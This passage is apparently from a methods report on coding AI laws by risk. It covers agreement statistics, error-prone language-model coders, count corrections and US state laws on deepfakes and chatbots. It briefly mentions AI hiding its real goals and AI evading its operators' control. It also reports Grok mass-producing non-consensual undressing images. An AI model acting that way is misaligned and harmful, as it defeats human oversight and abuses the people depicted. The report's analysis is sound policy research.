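A score of 3 shows that a document sets out measures in detail, but not who, if anyone, has to follow them or what happens if they don't. A voluntary standard with clear testing procedures can score as high as a statute that imposes fines. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* acknowledges that its depth measure does not capture whether the measures would work in practice.

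The project records each document's legal status and the kinds of people or organizations it governs, but as separate facts about the document as a whole. Combining these facts with the risk scores removes proposals and voluntary codes from the count, but doesn't show which risks a law imposes duties about. One section of a law may impose duties about fraud while another only expresses concern about weapons. The project also doesn't sort documents by what causes a risk, as Slattery and colleagues do for the risks in their database, so its scores can't directly separate laws on misuse from laws on loss of control.

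*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026), a forum post, scored 21 governance instruments on 29 risks, using a scale that gives enforcement its own score. The instruments included the EU AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A 0 means no mention of the risk, a 1 means a mention in a preamble or statement of principles, a 2 means specific requirements or recommended practices, and a 3 means provisions with enforcement, such as audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body. The same text can get quite different scores on the two scales.

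| What the document contains on a risk | MIT and CSET score | Franklin's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| A sentence of concern in the preamble | 2 | 1 |
| A page of detailed but voluntary practices | 3 | 2 |
| A page of detailed duties with fines | 3 | 3 |

Franklin's 609 scores averaged 0.64 out of 3, between "not addressed" and "mentioned". When Franklin grouped the 29 risks into eight categories, 58% of the combinations of instrument and category scored 0 and only 2% scored 3. Almost all the top scores came from two EU laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act.

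The 0.64 average is a weak measure of how well the law covers AI risks. The 21 instruments include declarations and company policies, and no voluntary or corporate instrument scored 3 on any risk. Narrow instruments also lower the average, because a strict law on one risk rightly scores 0 on most others. Some of the 29 items are remedies rather than risks, such as "deceptive alignment monitoring" (checking for AI systems that hide their real goals) and "crisis coordination mechanisms", and an instrument can address a risk seriously without using the remedy on the list. Franklin worked alone, but the scores, excerpts and reasoning are public, so others can check them.

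On alignment and control, the category closest to loss of control, Anthropic's policy scored 2.3 and the EU AI Act 1.3. A researcher who counted company promises together with laws would overstate how well the laws cover loss of control.

### Coding SB 243

The first step in coding a law is to check its status and find its final text. LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025) shows that California enacted SB 243. The governor approved it on October 13, 2025, and it became Chapter 677 of that year's statutes.

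According to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), the law regulates companion chatbots, which are AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. It excludes customer service bots. This definition points to 5.1, "overreliance and unsafe use", which covers people who treat AI systems as human or become emotionally dependent on them.

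Then the coder lists the duties and matches each to a risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes the main ones. An operator must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have procedures to prevent content about suicide or self-harm, and it must direct users in danger to crisis lines. It must publish the procedures and report on them every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Regulations Approved by California Gov. Newsom* (2025) reported that an operator that knows a user is a minor must also give extra notices and take steps to limit sexually explicit content.

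The rules on self-harm and sexual content fit 1.2, "exposure to toxic content". They describe procedures in detail, so a score of 3 is easy to justify. The self-harm rules also fit 5.1, which covers overreliance. Slattery and colleagues illustrate this risk with a person in a mental health crisis who seeks therapy from an AI they have grown attached to and receives destructive advice. SB 243 is meant to prevent a very similar situation.

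The notice that the chatbot is an AI is harder to classify. One coder may give 5.1 a 3, reasoning that the notice reduces overreliance because people are less likely to depend on a companion they know is software. Another may reason that the notice prevents deception but does little for a user who knows the companion is artificial and depends on it anyway. That coder might give 5.1 a 2, because the law's definition implies the risk, and consider whether the notice belongs under 3.1, "false or misleading information". Category 7.4, "lack of transparency", is about how a system reaches its decisions, so it does not fit the notice, though the word "disclosure" may suggest it.

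The last step is to record what the MIT scale omits. SB 243 binds companies that offer companion chatbots in California. People injured by a company's violation of the law can sue it, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. This probably rates a 3 on Franklin's scale, although the scale's examples of enforcement don't include private lawsuits.

### Coding the acquisition training act

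The AI Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act, a U.S. federal statute of October 2022, sets up an AI training program for officials who buy goods and services for the government. At first sight it fits none of the 24 risks, because it provides for staff training and doesn't restrict any AI system.

The act also requires the training to cover the risks AI poses, such as discrimination and privacy, and ways to reduce them, such as identifying AI that is reliable and safe. One coder may therefore give a 2 to 1.1 (discrimination), 2.1 (privacy) and 7.3 (robustness), since a 2 requires only a brief mention. Another coder, also following the written instructions, may decide that listing a risk as a training topic does not meet the rule that a document must address the risk itself, and give all 24 risks a 1.

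Neither coder should give a 2 to "governance failure", because a training requirement alone does not describe how oversight fails. Officials who don't understand AI are likely to oversee it badly, but that reasoning comes from the coder.

The table shows how far apart two defensible readings of the scale can be for these two laws.

| Law | Risk | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
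| SB 243 | Exposure to toxic content | 3 | 3 |
| SB 243 | Overreliance and unsafe use | 2 | 3 |
| SB 243 | False or misleading information | 1 | 2 |
| Acquisition training act | Unfair discrimination | 1 | 2 |
| Acquisition training act | Compromise of privacy | 1 | 2 |
| Acquisition training act | Lack of capability or robustness | 1 | 2 |

The two laws together mention two risks on the narrow reading and six on the broad one. Most of the disagreement is over whether to score a risk 1 or 2, so it affects how many risks the laws appear to cover more than how thoroughly they cover them. Counts of laws that merely mention a risk are therefore the least reliable result of this kind of coding, especially for risks that few laws mention, where a few generous scores could double the count.

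A better codebook would settle these cases in advance. It could require coders to score the harm a duty is meant to reduce, whatever words the law uses, and to count a list of topics to study as a mention, not a measure. Separate columns could record whether each duty is binding, who must comply, and what the penalty is. Even a coder who took the broad reading would then record large differences between the two laws. SB 243 puts duties on companies and exposes them to lawsuits, while the training act puts a duty only on the government and sets no penalty.

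## Checking whether the sorting can be trusted

A codebook that settles hard cases in advance should make two coders agree more often. Researchers test this by having both coders sort the same laws independently and comparing their answers. They can also test a language model by treating it as one of the coders. The results are easy to misread when few laws address a risk, as with loss of control.

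### Measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two coders gave the same answer. It is simple but can be misleadingly high. If one coder reads 200 laws carefully and finds seven that address loss of control, while a second reads nothing and answers "no" 200 times, they agree on 193 laws, or 96.5%.

Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that would occur by chance. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures, gives the formula:

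kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement expected if each coder had assigned the same number of "yes" and "no" answers to the laws at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The careful coder above says "no" to 96.5% of the laws. A coder who always says "no" would agree with the careful coder on those 96.5%, which is also the agreement expected by chance, so Po equals Pe and kappa is 0.

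Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is again perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Its advantage is that it works with any number of coders, with laws that some coders skipped, and with ordered scores. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) used alpha to compare several AI models' safety ratings of answers, and also reported kappa for each pair of models and the raw percentages.

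Researchers often use a weighted kappa for a scale such as the mapping project's 1 to 3, because it treats scores of 1 and 3 as a worse disagreement than scores of 1 and 2. In the common quadratic version, the penalty grows with the square of the distance between the scores, so the larger gap counts four times as much.

Researchers don't agree on a minimum acceptable kappa. A widely used scale labels kappas from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives 0.60 as the usual minimum for strong agreement but adds that many texts recommend 0.80.

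### Why rare categories need care

Two pairs of coders can disagree on the same number of laws and still deserve very different levels of trust. In the table, each pair reads 200 laws and disagrees on seven.

| | Rare risk | Common risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say yes | 3 | 60 |
| Only the first says yes | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second says yes | 3 | 3 |
| Neither says yes | 190 | 133 |
| Percentage agreement | 96.5% | 96.5% |
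| Agreement expected by chance | 93.7% | 56.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.44 | 0.92 |

For the rare risk, the first coder says "yes" to 3.5% of the laws and the second to 3%. By chance, they would both say "yes" to about 0.1% of the laws and both say "no" to 93.6%, so they would agree on 93.7%. They could beat chance by at most 6.3 percentage points, and they beat it by 2.8. Dividing 2.8 by 6.3 gives 0.44. For the common risk, they could beat chance by at most 43.3 points, and they beat it by 39.8.

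Between them, the coders flagged ten laws for the rare risk, but they agreed on only three. A study could report three, six, seven or ten laws, depending on whose answers it used. For the common risk, the total could only range from 60 to 67.

Kappa is also unstable when a category is rare. If one of the three shared "yes" answers became a disagreement, kappa would fall from 0.44 to 0.31. If the second coder agreed with one of the four flags that only the first coder raised, it would rise to 0.56. The same changes to the common risk would move kappa by about 0.01.

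Some researchers blame low kappas of this kind on a flaw in the statistic, which they call the kappa paradox. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal reasoning extracted from court judgments, raters scoring one quality matched exactly on 78.6% of items and were never more than one point apart, yet kappa was −0.11. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026) tested a language model's labels for emotions in online posts. For sadness, which appeared in 96% of the test posts, the model agreed with one human rater 90% of the time, but kappa was only 0.26.

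One remedy is a prevalence-adjusted kappa, which with two categories equals twice the observed agreement minus 1. *RupeeBias* (2026) adopted it because its reviewers judged nearly all of the translations they checked to be acceptable. That is reasonable if the question is whether most of the translations were good enough. In the table above, though, the adjusted kappa is 0.93 in both columns, so it doesn't show the one difference that matters. A count of laws on loss of control consists entirely of the rare "yes" answers, and an ordinary kappa of 0.44 correctly indicates that the coders can't agree on which laws belong in it.

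A low kappa can give useful information. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, three language models reviewed the same set of answers. In one category they agreed on a high percentage because nearly every verdict was "no", but the low kappa showed that they did not agree on which answers were the exceptions. The safest practice is to publish the four counts behind the statistic, as in the table, because readers can then calculate whichever measure they prefer.

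### The pilot test of the model coders

CSET reported that a team from MIT and CSET compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used it to classify more than 950 documents in the AGORA archive. According to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, the documents came from several US jurisdictions, and the test looked at cost, agreement among raters, and whether people and models broadly agreed. Neither account gives a figure for the agreement, so readers can't tell how well Claude did.

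A six-document test can show that a model misreads the instructions or gives every document a high score. It can also show where the team's reviewers disagree, which usually means the codebook needs work. Each document gets 24 risk scores, so every coder produces 144, which is enough to notice a strong general tendency.

Each risk has only six scores to check, too few to establish how often the model errs on that risk. A model that is wrong 39% of the time still has a 5% chance of getting all six right, so even a perfect result would rule out very little. The model was also chosen as the best of five on such a small sample that part of its lead may be due to luck. If so, its score will tend to overstate how well it does on other documents.

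Rare risks are harder still to test. The model later flagged 38 of 684 federal documents as mentioning the category closest to loss of control, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". A random sample of six of those 684 documents would have a 71% chance of including none of the 38. The test would then show whether the model avoids false flags, but not whether it finds real cases. Deliberately including laws that cover the category, such as California's SB 53, would test whether the model recognises it, but wouldn't show how many false flags to expect in an ordinary batch of documents.

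The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a similar test in more detail. Two people and eight language models sorted ten reports of AI incidents under five schemes, including the MIT list of 24 risks. With ten incidents, one changed answer moves the share of exact matches by 10 percentage points. On the 24 risks, the models that did worse than the human reviewers mostly fell short by about one incident, which the Initiative considers too small a gap to mean anything.

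Four of the eight models initially agreed with the human consensus on EU AI Act risk levels less often than chance would predict. The team had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning, especially where their ratings differed from the consensus, and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With these added, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the agreement between the two people on all five schemes. The clarifications came from mistakes on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may not fully carry over to new ones. The Initiative plans to keep a separate set of human-reviewed incidents to check this.

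Matching people can also be a low standard when those people often disagree with each other. The two reviewers' weighted kappa was 0.31 for the severity of harms and 0.56 for the EU AI Act levels. A model that does as well as they do can still produce unreliable labels.

### A larger test on company reports

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of a language model on the same 24 risks. They searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies for terms related to AI and its risks, which produced 7,085 passages. GPT-5.2 labeled whether each passage acknowledged an AI risk and, if so, which ones. It had to quote the words that supported each label.

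People then independently coded a random sample of 500 passages, chosen to include passages with and without a risk. Agreement (kappa) on whether a passage acknowledged any risk ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and each person, and from 0.43 to 0.72 between pairs of people. The ranges overlap, but overall the model agreed with people more than people agreed with one another.

Agreement was lower on which risks a passage acknowledged. Saeri and colleagues measured it with the Jaccard similarity, the number of labels that both coders chose divided by the number that at least one chose. If one coder chooses discrimination and privacy and the other chooses discrimination and fraud, they share one label out of three, so the similarity is 0.33. The average was 0.51 to 0.76 between the model and a person and 0.48 to 0.64 between two people. Even two people using the same definitions often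 chose different sets of risks.

This is the best available evidence that a language model can apply the 24 categories about as consistently as people can, but it applies less directly to laws. The passages were short extracts, generally chosen because they contained relevant words, whereas the mapping project uses its model to score whole documents on both whether they mention each risk and how fully they address it. The two projects also used different models. An average over all 24 risks could hide poor results on the rare ones, since a model that is good at recognising discrimination, which companies mention often, will score well even if it is bad at recognising loss of control.

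In the study by Saeri and colleagues, a person made 4,800 decisions about whether each of 200 companies had acknowledged each of 24 risks, after looking at the model's labels, the quoted evidence and the original documents. This kind of review is good at removing false flags, but it is less likely to find risks that the model overlooked, because nothing directs the reviewer to them. The reviewer also sees the model's answer first and may lean towards it.

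The mapping project has about 24,000 scores for its 1,000 documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses spot-checks to find mistakes and improve the tool. The Initiative says the method has been evaluated for reliability and that a systematic validation study is still under way.

### Errors that the mapping project found

The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that its model too readily counts a document as covering a risk when the document contains governance language, such as references to oversight or accountability. It advises readers to treat the scores as a guide to broad patterns, not as precise measurements.

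The other fault, already described, is that the model often applies "governance failure" to documents that merely set up oversight. The category came out among the most covered risks, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative said in a note on the map that the model's understanding was not good enough to support that conclusion.

It is unclear how much the rubric's rule against this has helped. The federal study used that rule, and "governance failure" was still the second most often mentioned risk, appearing in 267 of 684 documents (39%). Some of those documents may actually discuss failing oversight, but a person would have to read a sample to find out. The study recommends more extensive validation and methods that carry the uncertainty in the classifications through to the results.

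In the April 2026 update to *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the model also often confused adjacent stages in an AI system's life, such as deployment and monitoring, and relied heavily on explicit industry terms to recognise which industry a document was about. All of these faults are consistent with a model that responds more to a text's vocabulary than to what the text requires.

Language models can err in either direction. In 24 of the 27 cases in *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* where the model disagreed with people, it found an emotion where the person did not. The model in *Catching One in Five* (2026), which checked the conversations of automated customer-service agents for defects, missed about four out of five kinds of defect. Researchers therefore have to measure both false positives and missed cases on their own documents.

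### What errors do to a rare category

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 laws address loss of control. A coder finds 90% of these, which is 18 laws, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, which is 49. The coder reports 67 laws, more than three times the true number, and about three-quarters of them were flagged wrongly. A study could still correctly report an accuracy of 95%, because the coder classified 949 of the 1,000 laws correctly.

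The same coder's total is nearly right for a common risk. If 400 of the 1,000 laws address security flaws, the coder correctly flags 360 of them and wrongly flags 30 others. The total is 390 because the 40 missed laws and the 30 false flags nearly cancel out. A reader who compared the two totals would conclude that laws address security flaws about six times as often as loss of control, when the true ratio is 20 to 1.

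False flags therefore make neglected risks look less neglected. This affects the comparison between laws and experts' priorities, because a credulous coder most inflates the totals for risks that experts fear and few laws address. If no law addressed loss of control, this coder would still report 50 that did.

The model flagged 38 of 684 federal documents as mentioning an AI system that pursues its own goals. A false-flag rate of 5% would alone produce about 34 flags. The real rate may be much lower, and it plainly differs between risks. The model found no document that mentioned AI welfare and only nine that mentioned multi-agent risks, so it made few or no false flags in those categories. But loss of control shares more of its vocabulary with ordinary governance (words like "oversight" and "human control"), so the low rates in those two categories are little evidence of a low rate for loss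 of control.

### Correcting the count

If researchers know how often a coder errs, they can estimate the true number from the reported one. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. It uses the coder's sensitivity, which is the share of true cases the coder finds (here 90%), and specificity, which is the share of other cases the coder correctly excludes (here 95%).

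*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The share of laws that a coder flags is made up of the true cases that it finds plus the other laws that it flags by mistake:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

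In the example, the flagged share is 0.067. The top line is 0.067 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.017, and the bottom line is 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85. Dividing gives 0.02, or 20 laws in 1,000, which is the right answer.

The correction is exact here only because the example assumes that the error rates are known. In practice, researchers estimate them from a calibration set, a sample that people have coded, and for rare categories small errors in these estimates greatly change the corrected total. If the researchers estimated the false-flag rate at 4% instead of 5%, the corrected total would be 31 laws. At 6% it would be 8, and at 7% it would be below zero.

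If a calibration set contained 100 laws unrelated to loss of control and five were wrongly flagged, the true false-flag rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to 11%, and the corrected total anywhere from zero to nearly 60 laws. Because of this uncertainty, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) pairs the correction with a confidence interval and proposes a way to divide the human effort between true and false cases to narrow the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction with a specificity of 96.8%, so the researchers had to set the estimate to zero whenever the model flagged less than 3.2% of cases.

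The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same everywhere, but the mapping project has found that its model makes more false flags in documents full of governance language. Error rates measured on federal strategy papers would not suit state criminal statutes. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports an experiment in which an automatic scorer measured a difference of 11 percentage points between two conditions. The correction reduced the difference to about 3 points, with an interval from −15 to +20, which is too wide to show which condition had scored higher.

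*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when the coder can barely tell true cases from false ones, because the denominator of the formula is then close to zero. If the coder flags nothing, the correction has no flagged cases to work from. *Catching One in Five* makes this point about its defect checker, whose reports of zero defects revealed almost nothing about how many there were. The count of zero federal documents on AI welfare is more believable, because the topic is so unusual that a law about it would be hard to miss, but the zero alone doesn't prove that none exist.

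Even a perfect correction gives only a total. It doesn't show which 18 of the 67 laws were flagged correctly, and anyone who wants to examine what those laws require needs that list.

### Using people where they matter most

Newer methods combine a model's labels for every document with people's labels for a sample, without estimating sensitivity and specificity. In the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, researchers take the share that people found in the sample, add the model's share in the remaining documents, and subtract the model's share in the sample. Suppose people read a random 200 of the 1,000 laws and find 4 on loss of control (2%). The model flags 14 of those 200 (7%) and 53 of the other 800 (6.6%). The estimate is 2% + 6.6% − 7% = 1.6%, or about 16 laws. The model's false flags largely cancel out because they raise both of its shares.

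Another method, design-based supervised learning, lets researchers choose some documents for human review more often than others. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) explains that the method remains valid however biased the model is, as long as every document has a known chance of selection above zero. It also warns that such methods make false findings less likely but do not explicitly protect against missing real ones. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes software that carries out these corrections, including a package for the statistical language R. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) adds that the same amount of human coding gives more precise results if researchers keep the probability the model assigns to each possible label, not just its final choice.

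For rare risks, a simpler option is for people to read every law that the model flagged and a random sample of those it did not. In the example, they would read the 67 flagged laws and find the 18 that belong. If they also read 300 of the 933 unflagged laws and found no missed cases, they could be fairly confident that the model had missed fewer than ten and that the true total was between 18 and about 27. Reading these 367 laws gives a much narrower range than the standard correction did with its 100 calibration laws, and it also produces a list of the confirmed laws.

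For the federal documents, the first step would mean reading just 38 texts, which one person could do in a few days.

### Reliability and validity

The checks so far measure reliability, which is whether coders, or repeated runs of one model, give the same answer. They don't establish validity, which is whether a category captures what the researchers mean by it. In the MIT test on incidents, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same classification 94% of the time when it was given the same incident again, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 69% of the time. But a model that misunderstood "governance failure" could reach 100% by making the same mistake every time, and coders who shared a misunderstanding could also agree perfectly.

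Suppose a statute requires the operator of an AI system running a power plant to keep a manual shutdown switch that the system cannot disable, but never mentions AI with its own goals. If the codebook defines loss of control as "AI pursuing its own goals", careful coders will all say that the law does not address that risk, and their kappa will be 1. Yet the switch is one of the most obvious protections against loss of control. A broader definition, such as "any requirement for human oversight", would include the switch, but also a rule that a manager must review the decisions of hiring software, which is mainly about discrimination.

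*What is a protest anyway?* (2025) distinguishes errors that come from applying a definition badly from errors that come from an incomplete definition in research that uses language models to classify text. It argues that neither a better model nor a statistical correction can remove the second kind. Statistical corrections treat the human labels as the truth, but the people who made those labels followed the same incomplete definition, and a more accurate model would only reproduce their mistake more closely. Incorrectly worded definitions cause the same kind of problem, so the swapped definitions in the federal study's appendix would be a validity problem if coders used them.

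No single statistic measures validity, but researchers can test it by coding laws whose content they already know. SB 53 explicitly covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user, so if it is coded as not addressing loss of control, either the definition or the coder is at fault. Researchers can check for the opposite error with a law like the federal act on training procurement officials, which is full of governance language but does nothing about loss of control. If the model flags that act for loss of control, the team has found the bias that the MIT researchers described.

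Another check is to compare the model's labels with AGORA's own tags, many of which people assigned or reviewed using a different list of concepts. If the laws that the model flags for loss of control rarely have tags on safety or control, one of the two sets of labels is probably wrong. Finally, a lawyer who has never seen the codebook could read a sample of the rejected laws and say whether any would make it harder for an AI system to escape its operators. This would catch laws like the one with the shutdown switch, which don't show up in the agreement statistics.

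### What a trustworthy study reports

A reader deciding whether to believe a count of laws by risk should look for the following:

- the full codebook, the instructions given to the model, and the model's name and version;
- how many documents people checked, how they chose them, and whether they had already used the same documents to improve the instructions;
- how well people agreed with one another on those documents, beside how well the model agreed with them;
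- for each risk, the number of laws that both coders flagged, that only one flagged and that neither flagged, along with kappa or alpha;
- separate rates of missed laws and false flags, and a corrected total with a range around it;
- for any risk with only a few dozen flagged laws, a list of those laws, with the passage that earned each one its place.

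## Counting what enacted laws address

Nearly half of the AI laws that US states enacted in 2025 concern deepfakes. Trackers that sort enacted laws by subject rarely publish error rates or agreement scores, so their totals for each subject are only rough. But deepfakes are so far ahead of other subjects in the states that ordinary sorting errors would not change their rank.

### State laws by subject

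MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) sorted the 136 laws that the firm had counted by November 21, 2025 into four groups:

- 65 laws (48%) mostly restrict making or sharing deepfakes.
- 19 laws (14%) regulate only the government's own use of AI.
- 26 laws (19%) impose no duties. They set up study groups, for example, or allow tests of self-driving vehicles.
- 26 laws (19%) put specific duties on companies or professionals that build or use AI.

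The firm's final figures for the year barely changed these proportions. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counted 144 laws, of which 67 concerned deepfakes and 28 put duties on the private sector.

Bill counts differ sharply from counts of enacted laws. September 2025 slides from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL, 2025) sort that year's AI legislation by topic. Private-sector use had the most entries (475), followed by government use (251), criminal use (195), education (165) and health (152). The counts appear to cover every bill introduced, and one bill can fall under several topics. Legislators therefore proposed hundreds of bills to regulate companies but enacted fewer than 30 laws that impose duties on companies, so bill counts overstate how much of the law binds them.

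Stanford HAI's AI Index counts 150 state laws for 2025 and breaks them down by state, but not by subject. California passed 20, Texas 12 and New York 10, together more than a quarter of the total, so a subject that California takes up can look like a national trend.

The next table combines MultiState's 2025 figures with the more scattered evidence for 2026. The chatbot and health care figures for 2025 come from sorting MultiState's summaries of the 26 laws that impose duties on the private sector. A Utah law on mental health chatbots counts in both rows.

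| Subject | Enacted in 2025 | Enacted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 67 | Several, including Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools |
| Government use only | 19 | Several, including a Utah law on government websites |
| Health care and therapy | 10 | At least 6 on health insurers alone by July 1 |
| Chatbots | 5 | 14 by July 1 |
| Labels and records of origin | At least 1 | At least 2 |
| Broad laws on discrimination | 0 | Colorado narrowed its existing act |
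| Safety of frontier models | 2 | At least 1 |

Brennen found that the subjects of new state laws shifted toward chatbots, child safety and consumer protection in the first half of 2026. Brennen suspects that federal pressure contributed. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court but named child safety and data centers among the fields that states could keep regulating.

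### Deepfakes

Ballotpedia reported that 46 states had laws on sexually explicit deepfakes by January 9, 2026. Some of these laws concern images of children, others concern images of adults made without their consent, and 18 states had passed both kinds. By July, 48 states had laws on sexually explicit deepfakes.

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) examines whom these laws bind. The researchers started with the list of state laws kept by Public Citizen, an American consumer group, as of May 7, 2026. They selected the enacted laws that protect people of any age, which left 63 laws in 44 states. Their count of states is lower than Ballotpedia's partly because they excluded laws that protect only minors. They read each law and recorded which of 11 kinds of technology it regulates. These technologies help people make, spread or profit from such images,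 and include AI models, the apps built on them, app stores, search engines and payment companies.

A vast majority of the 63 laws target the individuals who make, request or share the images. Only five (8%) explicitly target a technology company or its product:

- California's law makes social media platforms provide a way to report the images.
- New York's lets a victim seek a court order that forces a website to remove them.
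- Tennessee's makes it an offence to produce or distribute software designed for making them.
- Arkansas's lets the attorney general sue the developer of an image generator that someone used to make them, if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards.
- Texas's covers AI apps and websites, which must remove an image within 72 hours of a reasonable request.

The Tennessee and Arkansas laws sound alike but apply to different cases. An app that was designed to undress people in photographs but that nobody has used yet could break Tennessee's law without breaking Arkansas's. A general image generator that thousands of people misuse could lead to liability in Arkansas but probably not in Tennessee, because its makers designed it for something else. A coder who gave both laws the same score for the same risk would miss this difference.

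Five is probably a slight undercount. MultiState's list for 2025 includes two more laws on sexual deepfakes that put duties on companies. California's AB 621 makes services liable if they knowingly or recklessly help a deepfake pornography site keep running, and Texas's HB 581 requires age checks on sites that offer tools for making artificial sexual material. Minnesota later banned anyone who controls an app or website from letting people use it to "nudify" an image. Even with all three added, close to nine in ten laws would be aimed at individuals.

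Ding and colleagues argue that laws of this kind can't prevent abuse at scale. In their main example, users of X prompted Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to undress women and girls in photographs. At one point in the winter of 2025–26, it produced more than 6,700 such images an hour, and no prosecutor could follow up cases at that rate. DU CAID, which publishes reports on state AI policy, says legislatures choose the individual approach because they know how to name a victim, define the harmful act, attach a penalty and refer to existing criminal codes. The large number of deepfake laws therefore shows that the subject is easy to legislate on as well as important to voters.

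Laws on election deepfakes are the smaller group. About 28 states had them by the start of 2026. Some require a disclaimer on AI-made political content, while others restrict deceptive content close to an election, allow lawsuits or empower election officials to issue corrections, according to Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms*. Free speech is a much greater obstacle to these laws than to laws on sexual images. At the start of 2026, Ballotpedia found that only three states banned such deepfakes before an election without exempting labelled material, and a federal judge had already blocked one California law. Alaska legislators removed a proposed ban from a bill before the House passed it in 2026, according to Public Citizen's *Tracker*.

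### Chatbots, health care, government and labels

Companion chatbots were the fastest-growing subject of enacted laws in 2026. Only California and New York passed laws on them in 2025. In the first half of 2026, six Democratic-controlled states and eight Republican-controlled states enacted laws on them or similar products. Brennen found that the parties agreed on warnings that a chatbot isn't human and on rules about self-harm and sexual content. They disagreed mainly on age checks and parental supervision, where Republicans wanted stricter rules.

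Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted 12 states with such laws on September 1. The laws were in effect in New York, California and Hawaii, and the other nine states' laws take effect in 2027. For late 2026, the count is therefore three states where companies must already comply, 12 states that have enacted a law, or 16 laws if those covering similar products are included (the two laws of 2025 plus Brennen's 14).

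California's legislators went further in their 2026 session, and by mid-September Governor Newsom had signed several more bills on chatbots, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

Health care laws are less visible than chatbot laws but almost as common. Of the 26 laws enacted in 2025 that impose duties on the private sector, ten concern medicine or therapy. Some protect patients from insurers. Maryland, Nebraska and Texas prohibit insurers from refusing to pay for treatment solely on the basis of an algorithm. Others protect the professions as well as patients. Illinois forbids therapists to let AI make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients in their place, and Oregon reserves titles such as "nurse" for humans. In 2026, at least six more laws restricted insurers' use of AI, in Republican states such as Iowa and Democratic states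 such as Washington.

These laws cover risks that the MIT taxonomy spreads over several categories. An insurer's algorithm that wrongly refuses a claim falls under "lack of capability or robustness", while a patient's trust in an AI therapist falls under "overreliance and unsafe use". Counting laws by risk therefore partly hides health care, which is one of the busiest fields of state AI law when laws are counted by industry.

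Laws on government use of AI tend to be modest. One California law requires police to disclose when AI wrote all or part of a report. Some broader bills are also narrowed to cover mostly the public sector. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act began as one of the most demanding proposals in the country, but by the time it passed in 2025, legislators had limited many of its duties to state agencies. The final law mainly bans companies from certain harmful uses.

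Labelling laws are meant to make AI content recognizable, whatever it shows. California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires the largest generators to put hidden marks in their output and offer free detection tools. From 2027, a second law will forbid platforms to knowingly offer generators that omit the marks. Washington enacted similar duties in 2026, and Orrick also lists a new Utah law on records of origin for government websites. In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) collected 43 American and European legislative documents on the subject from 2022 to January 3, 2025, only seven of which had become law. They also found that lawmakers' language often didn't match what the technology can do.

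Counting laws by their main subject can miss some of the risks they address. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 limits how far the government may restrict people's use of computers and AI. But Stanford HAI notes that it also requires anyone who runs critical infrastructure with AI to keep a risk management policy that lets humans override the system. A tracker would reasonably file the act under innovation, though it is one of the year's more interesting state laws for anyone looking for safeguards against loss of control.

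### Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination

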